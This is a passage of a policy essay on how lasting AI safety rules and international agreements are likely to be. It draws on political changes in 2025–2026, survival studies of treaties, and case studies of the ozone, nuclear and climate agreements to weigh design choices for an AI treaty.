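Most of China's binding AI rules concern content, social stability and personal data. China relies mainly on guidance and voluntary pledges to address catastrophic risks. Three Chinese companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 an industry alliance announced similar promises by 17 Chinese companies. Outsiders know little about whether the companies keep these promises. China's steadiness is therefore better evidence about censorship rules than about the kind of safety commitments an international agreement would need.

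### What caused each turn

The table gives the most likely trigger for each main change, judged by timing and by what officials said.

| Date | Change | Instrument | Direction | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order | Executive order | Looser | Election |
| February 2025 | US and Britain refused to sign in Paris | Nonbinding declaration | Looser | Competition; in the US, also the election |
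| Late 2025 | California and New York passed frontier laws | State statutes | Stricter | Lack of federal rules |
| June 2026 | US set up voluntary testing | Executive order | Stricter | New hacking capabilities |
| June 2026 | US restricted Mythos, then relented | Export control directive | Stricter, then looser | New hacking capabilities; reason for relenting unclear |
| July 2026 | EU postponed high-risk duties | Statute | Looser | Late standards, competition |
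| July 2026 | EU banned AI for making sexual images without consent | Statute | Stricter | Incident |
| September–October 2026 | US accord and task force | Voluntary pledge, task force | Stricter, without legal duties | Incidents, public concern |

Republicans had promised the revocation before the 2024 election, so the election result explains it well. The election explains little of what happened in 2026, because the same president loosened and tightened policy within months. This is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, since Trump alone controlled the instruments involved.

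Competition with China is a poor predictor of policy on its own, because it has pushed toward both less oversight and more. It helped shorten the testing period from 90 days to 30, but it was also behind the fear that foreigners would get hold of Mythos. Officials held less firmly to the belief that winning requires giving up oversight, which Abiri criticizes, once they saw a model as something a rival could use against them.

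Capabilities and incidents best explain the tightening in 2026. The June order came less than two months after Mythos, and the bills in Congress came within weeks of the Hugging Face hack. But incidents led more readily to stronger language than to stronger law. After the most alarming one, the federal government obtained an unenforced pledge and a task force, but no new rules. The approaching midterm elections probably mattered too, since voters in both parties were worried about AI and opposed new data centers.

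American AI policy changed direction several times in 18 months, whereas a similar cycle in finance takes years or decades. One reason may be that AI changes so quickly that officials keep facing new dangers before they have decided how to handle the previous ones.

### Unusually fragile, or just young?

Several events since 2023 suggest that AI safety rules and pledges are unusually fragile. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, the Mythos directive lasted less than three weeks, and two leading developers loosened their promises within two years of the Seoul summit. Even the EU, whose statutes are hard to change, postponed duties before they took effect. AI also has features that could make its rules and pledges short-lived, including rich developers that compete with each other and technical thresholds that soon go out of date.

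But almost everything on that list is a weak instrument, which would be fragile in any field. Showing that AI itself makes commitments fragile would require comparing AI orders and statutes with orders and statutes in other fields, each with its own kind, over similar periods.

The record of AI safety statutes is too short to estimate how long they will last. By December 2026, the EU, California and New York acts had existed for a combined four and a half years or so, counting from when each became law, and no legislature had repealed any of them. If each act had a 5% chance of repeal per year, the chance of all three surviving this long would be about 79%. At 20% per year, it would still be about 37%. These rates imply very different lifespans, but the evidence so far is hardly enough to distinguish them.

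If the EU's postponement counts as a substantial change, the rate is one change in four and a half years, or about 22% a year, several times the rate for federal programs. One event is too few for such a precise estimate, and the act's new bans and enforcement powers strengthen it even as the postponement weakens it.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that AI commitments that depend on one leader's or one company's consent have changed quickly, with some changes loosening control and others tightening it. The hardest test for the EU act will probably be the new deadline of December 2027, and for the state laws it will probably be the next serious attempt in Congress to override them. Trump's testing order will not come under a new president until January 2029.

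## Statistical studies of how long international agreements survive

AI agreements have a short record, but governments have made thousands of agreements on other subjects, from extradition to food aid, and researchers have used survival analysis to study how long several large groups of them lasted. Much of the debate concerns the United States, which can often make the same promise as either a treaty or an executive agreement. Treaties have lasted longer, but scholars disagree about whether their legal form is the reason.

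### Treaties and executive agreements compared

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's yearly list of agreements in force, as shown in a companion guide. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties, and about 20% of all the agreements ended during the study.

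Treaties and executive agreements tend to cover different subjects: 94% of extradition agreements were treaties, compared with 1% of defense agreements. Nyarko therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for subject, partner country and the president who signed. Some versions also adjust for divided government and the president's support in the Senate. Treaties lasted longer in every version. According to the model, a typical executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, and a comparable treaty had a 15% chance.

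If the risk is constant over the 30 years, these figures imply that the executive agreement has about a 2.3% chance of ending each year (1 − 0.5^(1/30)) and the treaty about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.85^(1/30)). The model's "typical" agreement is a defense agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, which was more likely to end than most. Across the whole dataset, about 1.2% of agreements ended each year.

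It is also a simplification to assume a constant hazard, meaning that an agreement still in force is equally likely to end in any year. An agreement with a five-year term is unlikely to end in its second year and very likely to end in its fifth. The agreements that ended had lasted only 7.3 years on average, which suggests that many ended early. However, that average is skewed toward short-lived agreements, because one made as late as 2005 could be included only if it ended early.

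### The treaty as a signal

Nyarko's preferred explanation comes from the political scientist Lisa Martin. Suppose an agreement is worth 15 to a president who means to keep it and 5 to one who expects to drop it soon, and getting two-thirds of the Senate to vote for it takes favors and concessions worth 10. Only the committed president gains from seeking a treaty, so other governments can take a treaty as a sign of commitment. Most executive agreements are no such sign, because Congress authorized them in advance by statute and the president needs no new votes.

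If this explanation is right, treaties should have the largest advantage over executive agreements when the president's party is weak in the Senate and a treaty is hardest to get approved. Nyarko's estimates imply that treaties had a 73% lower hazard of ending than executive agreements when the party was weak there and 69% lower when it was strong. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and every treaty needed votes from both parties.

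Nyarko adds that custom could produce the same pattern even if treaties took no extra effort to make. Once presidents have used treaties mainly for long-term promises, other governments come to expect treaties to be used this way. Presidents then have a reason to keep those promises so that their treaties remain believable.

### The case for executive agreements

In *Treaties' End* (2008), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued that the United States should replace nearly all its treaties with agreements approved by majorities in both houses of Congress. She considered treaties harder to make and less reliable. Many treaties need a separate statute before they take effect in American law, so the United States can ratify a treaty and then fail to carry it out. A president can also leave a treaty more easily than an agreement whose statute restricts withdrawal.

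How easy an agreement is to leave may matter less than Hathaway suggests. Nyarko cites a random sample of international agreements in which 70% had withdrawal clauses. Such a clause would let a later president leave lawfully whether or not the agreement was a treaty.

Nyarko's results also provide little evidence about Hathaway's proposal. Hathaway regards an executive agreement as an adequate substitute for a treaty only if Congress approves it after the negotiations. She found only a handful of such agreements, so nearly all the executive agreements in Nyarko's data are of a kind she did not recommend. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, notes that agreements Congress approves afterwards may last about as long as treaties, while those it authorizes in advance tend to expire sooner.

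### Agreements that were meant to be short

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties intended each agreement to last. An agreement drops off the State Department's list whether the parties abandon it, replace it with an updated version, or let it expire on schedule.

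This omission could account for the whole difference. Suppose 41 of every 100 executive agreements reached a planned expiry date within 30 years, and the other 59 had the same 15% chance of ending as a treaty. About nine of the 59 would end, for a total of 50, which matches Nyarko's estimate. Executive agreements would then look far more fragile than treaties even though they were no more likely to break down.

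Koremenos based her reply on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders judged what problems the parties had faced, and a separate team recorded the provisions the parties had chosen. More than half of the agreements were set to last for a fixed period.

About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, meaning that either later events could greatly change who gained, or nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. These agreements were more likely to have fixed terms. A government that fears being trapped in a bad bargain may keep a five-year promise that it would break, or never make, if it were permanent. Among the 76 agreements that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to involve high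 uncertainty and to have fixed terms.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how short terms can help cooperation last. It propped up coffee prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected their harvests to grow. Neither group would have accepted the other's preferred quotas permanently, but both could accept quotas that lasted a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

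The United States joined the coffee agreements because it feared that unstable prices would ruin Latin American economies during the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it would probably have refused to join a permanent cartel. The chain of agreements lasted about 25 years, and she argues that it ended because it had solved the problem.

Permanent agreements can last because they require little of their members. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements required more of the United States than the UN convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date.

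She did not add expiry dates to Nyarko's data and rerun the analysis, so her reply does not show how much of the treaties' advantage would remain after accounting for planned expiry. The coffee agreements show that a short agreement can be serious, but they do not explain the gap between the two forms, because the United States joined them by treaty.

### Age and strength

In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine (2019) makes a broader objection. The State Department's list doesn't record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have agreed to end it. Only an American withdrawal tells us much about whether the United States keeps its word. Agreements that a party violates or that everyone has forgotten can also stay on the list for decades.

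Nyarko responds that an expiry date can reflect doubts about reliability, since a government that distrusts its partner may insist on a short term. Swaine accepts that this may be partly true but says nobody can tell how often it happens or which side had the doubts.

Swaine also questions the signalling theory. Other governments often must commit before they know which form the president will use, especially in negotiations among many countries. Senators, rather than presidents, sometimes insist on a treaty, as they did for two arms-control agreements with Moscow. Cohen suggests that presidents may even prefer the Senate route for agreements they care less about, because losing the vote would matter less to them. The Obama administration sent the Senate a convention on disability rights that largely matched existing American law, and the Senate did not approve it. If this is common, a treaty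 is a poor sign of a president's commitment.

### How alliances end

Research on military alliances partly avoids this problem because it records how each alliance ended. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 alliances between pairs of countries, signed from 1816 to 1989.

| How the alliance ended | Alliances | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| A member broke it or left early | 105 | 8.8 years |
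| Members replaced its main promises | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It ended on schedule | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Still in force in 2001, or continued under a new agreement | 44 | Not known |

Broken alliances lasted slightly longer than those that ended on schedule. Judging reliability by age alone would therefore make the broken ones seem more reliable, the mistake Koremenos and Swaine warn about.

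Leeds and Savun expected alliances to end early when there was a change in the conditions that had made them worthwhile. The hazard of violation or renegotiation rose by 88% once a member's share of world military and economic power had changed by more than a tenth. It rose by 62% after a large fall in the threat from other countries, though this result depends on the cutoff for a large fall. The hazard more than tripled when a member formed an alliance with another country, but some governments probably looked for a new ally because they already wanted to leave the existing alliance.

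A change in a member's political system raised the hazard by 53%. Leeds and Savun counted only shifts of at least two points on 11-point scales of democracy and autocracy, so most elections would not qualify. Their study therefore shows that alliances are vulnerable to revolutions and coups, but it does not show whether an ordinary change of leader threatens them.

About three-quarters of the alliances were formal treaties that needed ratification. The rest were less formal instruments, such as executive agreements and exchanges of diplomatic notes. It is unclear whether ratification reduced violations. The estimated hazard of violation was 20% lower for ratified treaties, but the margin of error runs from 57% lower to 48% higher. Members were also less likely to renegotiate ratified treaties, although that result is only weakly significant.

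An alliance's content had clearer effects than its legal form. Alliances that also covered other subjects, such as trade, had a 62% lower hazard of violation. A fixed term raised the hazard of renegotiation by 168% but had no clear effect on violation, which supports Koremenos's view that short terms help partners adjust. Against expectations, alliances that required more military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in violation, possibly because members quarreled over these demanding provisions early on.

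Having a democratic member cut the hazard of violation by 55%, but democracies may keep more promises partly because they choose ones that are easier to keep. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found that alliances between democracies were more likely to promise consultation in a future crisis than to commit their members in advance. The same problem affects the other results. Governments on good terms may be more willing to link an alliance to trade, and their good relations, rather than the trade link, may protect the alliance.

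### Who leaves international organizations

A government can also break a long-term commitment by leaving the organization that administers it. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, about 80% of them voluntary and the rest suspensions. The dataset covers 534 organizations, each with at least three member countries, a permanent staff and regular meetings.

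Countries withdrew from international organizations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or about 3.6 times a year. Even if only 2,000 memberships existed in an average year, which is probably too low, the chance of a given membership ending in withdrawal each year would be under 0.2%. This rate understates how often commitments fail, because a government can remain a member while refusing to pay its dues or blocking decisions.

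Countries were more likely to withdraw from international organizations when their preferred policies had moved away from those of other members. Countries that were losing power were also more likely to withdraw, perhaps because they expected to have even less influence later. Nationalist and populist governments did not withdraw consistently more often than others, although nationalism or populism could explain some individual exits. Organizations with strong enforcement powers did not lose members more often than weak ones, which is evidence against the idea that strict agreements drive governments away.

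Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. Governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The United States then negotiated lower costs and canceled its departure before the waiting period ended.

About half of the countries that leave an organization later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Reagan, rejoined under George W. Bush, left under Trump and rejoined under Biden. It is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. One country's membership can depend on who is president even if nationalism and withdrawal are not linked in general.

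Most withdrawals do not lead other countries to leave, but withdrawals by powerful countries are more likely to. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. They may have followed Britain or shared its complaints. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), the same two researchers doubt that withdrawals generally cause organizations to collapse, though the loss of a founding member raises the risk. The remaining members often agree more closely and can continue without the country that left.

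### Agreements missing from the data

None of these studies measures how long nonbinding commitments last. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) reports that such commitments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements in American practice. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway assembled two databases containing more than 3,000 nonbinding commitments, including joint statements by governments and formal agreements between agencies. Many of the most important and controversial recent American agreements were wholly or largely nonbinding.

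The government did not traditionally keep a central record of these commitments, and recent legislation has closed only part of that gap. Researchers cannot calculate a hazard rate without a list of when each commitment began and ended. Many nonbinding statements never formally end, because governments just stop acting on them. The declarations from the AI summits belong to this group, so neither the 2.3% nor the 0.5% rate applies to them.

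The growth of nonbinding commitments could also distort comparisons between treaties and executive agreements. If presidents use nonbinding texts for the promises that Congress or a successor is most likely to reject, the remaining binding agreements will look more durable than they would if the data included every promise.

### Does the legal form make a difference?

Nyarko's findings fit two explanations. The treaty form may protect an agreement, for example because senators who voted for it would object if a president abandoned it. Or presidents may choose treaties for promises that already have broad support and would have lasted in any form. Adjusting for subject, country and president does not distinguish between these explanations, because two defense agreements that the same president made with the same country can still differ in how much each government wanted them.

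Recording planned expiry dates and the reason each agreement ended would show how often executive agreements break down, but not whether the treaty form prevents breakdowns. The best test would compare similar promises that became treaties or executive agreements almost by chance, much as Freitas-Groff compared referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Close Senate votes would not work well for this, because a rejected treaty may never take effect in any form, leaving no executive agreement for comparison.

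The difference between 2.3% and 0.5% a year is therefore probably larger than the effect of form alone, and turning a weakly supported executive agreement into a treaty would probably reduce its hazard by less than three-quarters. But the two-thirds vote could still be useful to other governments, because an agreement that wins it must have supporters in both parties, and some of them are likely to remain in office after the president leaves.

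## International agreements that met a change of government

Survival statistics show how often agreements end, but not what happens to an agreement while it lasts if a member's new government no longer wants it. Five famous cases show more of this, though they are not a representative sample. They are the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Iran nuclear deal, the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

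As with domestic rules, an agreement can stay in force while members ignore it, and members can also keep to its limits after it has lapsed.

| Agreement | Legal form | Verification | Cost of leaving | Text | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Treaty | Members' own data, air samples | Loss of trade in the chemicals | In force, much stricter | Members have almost stopped making the main chemicals |
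| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Very close inspection | Small for the US, large for Iran | Collapsed in stages, 2018–2025 | Iran complied until 2019 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Six months' notice | Ended in 2019 | Russia broke it, according to the US |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Inspections until 2020, then intelligence | Three months' notice | Expired in 2026 | Both sides largely kept the limits while it lasted |
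| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Treaty; executive agreement in the US | Members' own reports, expert review | One year's notice | In force without the US | World emissions still rising in 2024 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Treaty | Inspections | Three months' notice, sanctions in practice | In force | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |

### The ozone treaty became cheaper to keep

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members may not trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that left would lose suppliers and customers, and the potential loss grew as more countries joined.

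The Montreal Protocol's first schedule would have only halved the use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Members can tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone without a new round of ratification, and by 1992 they had agreed that richer countries would stop production by 1996. In 1990 they also set up a fund to help pay poorer members' costs of switching to substitutes. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed limits for years but supported an international limit in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

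In 1995, just after Republicans had won the House of Representatives, some of them introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Arizona passed a law declaring CFC production legal in the state. The bills failed, and the phase-out went ahead on schedule. Manufacturers that had already paid to switch from CFCs defended the phase-out because they did not want to compete with cheap CFCs again, which is an example of the policy feedback that Pierson described.

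Verification under the Montreal Protocol is fairly weak. Members report their own production, and nobody inspects factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. The ozone layer recovers over decades, so a six-year delay in detection did limited damage. An AI agreement between two states could easily collapse with a delay that long if each state's compliance depends on what it sees the other doing.

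### Iran kept its side and the United States left

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted close monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the United States, the EU and the UN lifted sanctions. Nobody signed the document. During the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen", and President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

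Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Trump's administration thought the Iran nuclear deal too lenient and objected that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Critics also feared that Iran would do secret nuclear work that inspectors would miss. But IAEA reports showed that Iran complied at first and reduced its compliance only as American sanctions intensified. The deal failed because the American government no longer wanted it, even though the inspections worked.

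The other parties stayed in the agreement, but they could not give Iran the economic benefits it had bargained for. American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so large European companies pulled out to protect their American business. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%.

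President Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal did lasting damage, even though his successor, President Biden, wanted to rejoin. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden had no power to give one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that September Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore UN sanctions.

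The Iran nuclear deal might have lasted longer as a treaty, but President Obama could not have made it one. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and in September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal. Its legal form was weak partly because its support was weak, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The same difficulty affects the statistics on treaties and executive agreements.

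### Two arms treaties, one broken and one expired

Fifteen months after leaving the Iran deal, Trump also withdrew the United States from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to observe the other.

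Those inspections ended in 2001, so the treaty's reputation for strong verification does not fit its last 18 years. In 2014 the Obama administration said that Russia had developed and tested a banned missile, which the Kremlin denied (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The accusation contributed to the American withdrawal in 2019, when, by the American account, Russia had been violating the treaty for at least five years. China's many missiles of the banned type, which the treaty did not restrict, also contributed. Within three weeks of leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

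New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, and either side could leave with three months' notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither ever gave notice. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine but promised to keep to the limits.

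Russia seems mostly to have kept to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes State Department reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above them, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The limits therefore held for a few years without inspections, but American officials were less certain of this because they had only satellites and other intelligence to rely on.

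New START's expiry date did more harm than its exit clause, because it made the treaty's survival depend on who held office on a particular day. The treaty was due to expire on February 5, 2021, and Trump had offered a short extension on conditions that Russia rejected. Biden took office 16 days before the deadline and agreed to the full five years, so the change of government kept the treaty in force. The treaty did not allow a second extension. When the next deadline came, Trump was president again and no successor treaty was ready.

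In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally reply before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia's foreign ministry first said it was no longer bound, but Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal extension of at least six months, according to *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (Isachenkov, 2026), but the Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal.

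On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted. By December there were still no negotiations on a successor treaty, according to the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

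Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends letting the treaty's limits expire. Schneider argues that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so an extension would have bound only the United States, which might soon face two nuclear equals, Russia and China. The claim that only the United States would have been bound is too strong if Russia was still roughly within the limits. The concern about China is harder to answer, because a limit between two countries becomes less useful to both when a third is building up its arsenal quickly.

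Russia and the United States may keep to New START's limits for a while after the treaty's end. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still described a Russian increase beyond those limits as a possibility. Such an increase could expand Russia's deployed arsenal by up to 60%, and crews could arm bombers within hours or days. It is unclear how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues that the two governments had decided they needed fewer weapons and then wrote those numbers into their treaties. But the Federation of American Scientists says both countries planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. Such plans take years to change, and could keep behavior steady after a treaty lapses.

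Disputes on other subjects also damaged these talks. Russia linked New START to the war in Ukraine, and China broke off nuclear talks with the United States over its arms sales to Taiwan. Similar disputes could disrupt talks on AI between the same governments.

### Paris bends when a member leaves

The Paris Agreement requires each member to set a climate target and report on its progress, but not to meet the target. Obama brought the United States in by executive agreement in 2016. Members could not give notice of withdrawal in the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so Trump's first exit took effect only in November 2020, the day after he lost the election. Biden rejoined three and a half months later. Trump's second exit took effect in January 2026.

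Nearly all the other members stayed. Their reasons for belonging did not depend on the United States, as Iran's had, and they had little to gain by leaving, since a government that loses interest can set a weak target or miss a strong one. For the same reason, the agreement's survival is weak evidence of its success. World emissions reached a record in 2024, and only 13 of 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for new targets. American emissions had been falling since about 2007, mainly because gas, wind and solar power replaced coal, and the first exit did not visibly change that trend.

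Easy return is useful when governments change, but it also makes leaving easier, since a successor can recover most of what a president gives up by withdrawing. Return may be harder after the second US exit from the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 Trump also announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, and only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

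### A temporary treaty that became permanent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from having them. In exchange, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Several governments, including West Germany and Italy, refused to renounce nuclear weapons permanently, so the treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years.

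In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made it permanent, without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons received promises in return, including a treaty banning nuclear tests and stronger reviews every five years. They also gave up the chance to let the NPT lapse if the five recognized nuclear-weapon states did not disarm. With a new deadline, the NPT's survival would have depended on who governed the main powers that year, as New START's did. The coffee agreements survived several deadlines because their members wanted to bargain again. Permanence therefore probably suits an agreement best when most members are already content with its terms.

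North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, suspended it one day before it took effect, and in January 2003 said it needed only one more day's notice to leave. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN then imposed sanctions, which made North Korea poorer but did not make it give up its weapons. The treaty's other members have never formally agreed on whether it left.

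The NPT's wider record is much better. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and only three of them acquired the weapons after 1970, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. South Africa gave up the weapons it had built, and three other states gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline, though, and while the treaty and the restraint it calls for have both lasted, the treaty was not the only cause of that restraint. American alliances gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want nuclear weapons, and export controls made the weapons harder to build.

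### Checking an earlier set of lessons

Wasil and colleagues reviewed five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. They examined each one's purpose, powers, decision-making and a case of suspected violation, then drew lessons for AI. They did not compare arrangements with a given feature to similar ones without it, so their lessons are suggestions about what works.

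These agreements mainly show that verification is essential, and the convention banning biological weapons is a strong example. The Soviet Union was a leading member, yet from 1973 to 1991 it ran a secret weapons program that employed more than 50,000 people. The convention survived this cheating, but it had no inspections, and the West learned the program's scale from defectors.

Verification does less to keep the text in force. The Iran deal and New START provided for intrusive inspections and are no longer in force, while the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement have no on-site inspections and remain in force. Inspections probably didn't cause this difference, because governments insist on them when they distrust each other and have a lot to lose, and agreements between such governments are more likely to fail anyway. As in the repeated game, inspectors can't stop a member from leaving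 openly.

The review's advice that agreements must adapt to new technology fits better. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten limits by vote, but the Wassenaar group decides by consensus. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates to the group's lists of controlled goods. The other members cannot expel Russia, so some have coordinated new controls outside the group.

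Wasil and colleagues also recommend sharing benefits with members. The Montreal Protocol's fund and the NPT's help with civilian nuclear energy both support this. Under the Iran deal, however, a single member could take away most of the benefit. A fund with many donors would be less exposed to one country's election.

According to the review, the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies depend on the UN Security Council for strong action, and Russia's veto protected Syria after it used chemical weapons. Montreal's trade limits avoid this problem because each member applies them at its own border. Many bodies in the review reserve seats for powerful states. This may help bring those states in, but it probably does little to keep them, since the United States had a leading role in every agreement covered here that it left.

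### How closely the cases resemble AI

The ratings below are rough judgments about what each agreement controls.

| Subject | States that matter most | Visibility of cheating | Commercial value | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | A few dozen producers | Good, but slow | Moderate, with substitutes | Slow |
| Iran's nuclear program | One | Good with inspectors | Low | Slow |
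| US and Russian missiles | Two, and increasingly China | Good for missiles, worse for warheads | None | Slow |
| Greenhouse gases | About ten large emitters | Fairly good | Very high | Slow |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | A few dozen able to build them | Good for large plants, worse for small ones | Low for weapons, high for energy | Slow |
| Most advanced AI | The US and China, perhaps soon others | Good for large data centers, poor for software | Very high | Very fast |

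Of these agreements, New START is the closest to an AI agreement in the number of states involved. The military analyst Paul Scharre argues, in a text collected by AI Safety Fundamentals, that arms control was easier when there were only two great powers. Two countries also lead in AI for now, which might make an agreement easier to reach. But New START lost support in Washington partly because a third country was catching up, and AI methods spread more easily than missiles.

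The arms treaties also controlled weapons that governments owned and nobody sold to the public. Private companies build most advanced AI and profit from it, so any limit would face organized domestic opposition. The Paris Agreement is the closest parallel, and its members accepted only targets they could miss without penalty. The Montreal Protocol overcame commercial opposition because the same companies could sell a substitute to the same customers. An AI limit would have that advantage only if safer systems were nearly as profitable as those it banned.

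A study of early nuclear policy in the same collection identifies another difference. Once a country is sure it could strike back after an attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its strength. The United States could therefore tolerate some doubt about whether Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Advanced AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so similar doubt about a rival's training runs could break an agreement.

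None of the five agreements dealt with a technology that changes as fast as AI. New START kept the same numerical limits throughout, and the NPT's members hold a full review every five years. Even the Montreal Protocol, the most adaptable of the five, took three years to replace its first schedule with one that phased out CFCs completely. American and Chinese developers now release several generations of models in that time.

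## Design choices for AI safety agreements

An AI agreement would have to update its technical limits much faster than those five treaties did, and its main commitment would have to last through several changes of government. Researchers have begun to draft texts that try to do both. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete fifteen-article treaty, to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) addresses how a limit on AI should end, which most such proposals neglect.

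Both proposals cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Governments might prefer a milder rule, such as a requirement to test models and report the results, but they would face most of the same choices.

### A treaty or a quick deal

Governments can reach a nonbinding deal within days. A three-day summit in September 2026 produced the AI incident channel between the United States and China and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. A later leader of either country could drop these promises without announcing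 it.

Scher and colleagues want a binding treaty backed by domestic law. Each member would pass the laws needed to punish forbidden research, because a treaty binds states but private companies do most of the research. These laws could also outlast the treaty. If an American president withdrew from the treaty, companies would still have to report their training runs until Congress repealed the law, unless Congress had tied those duties to membership. The survival statistics also favor treaties, though Koremenos's point about planned expiry dates weakens that evidence.

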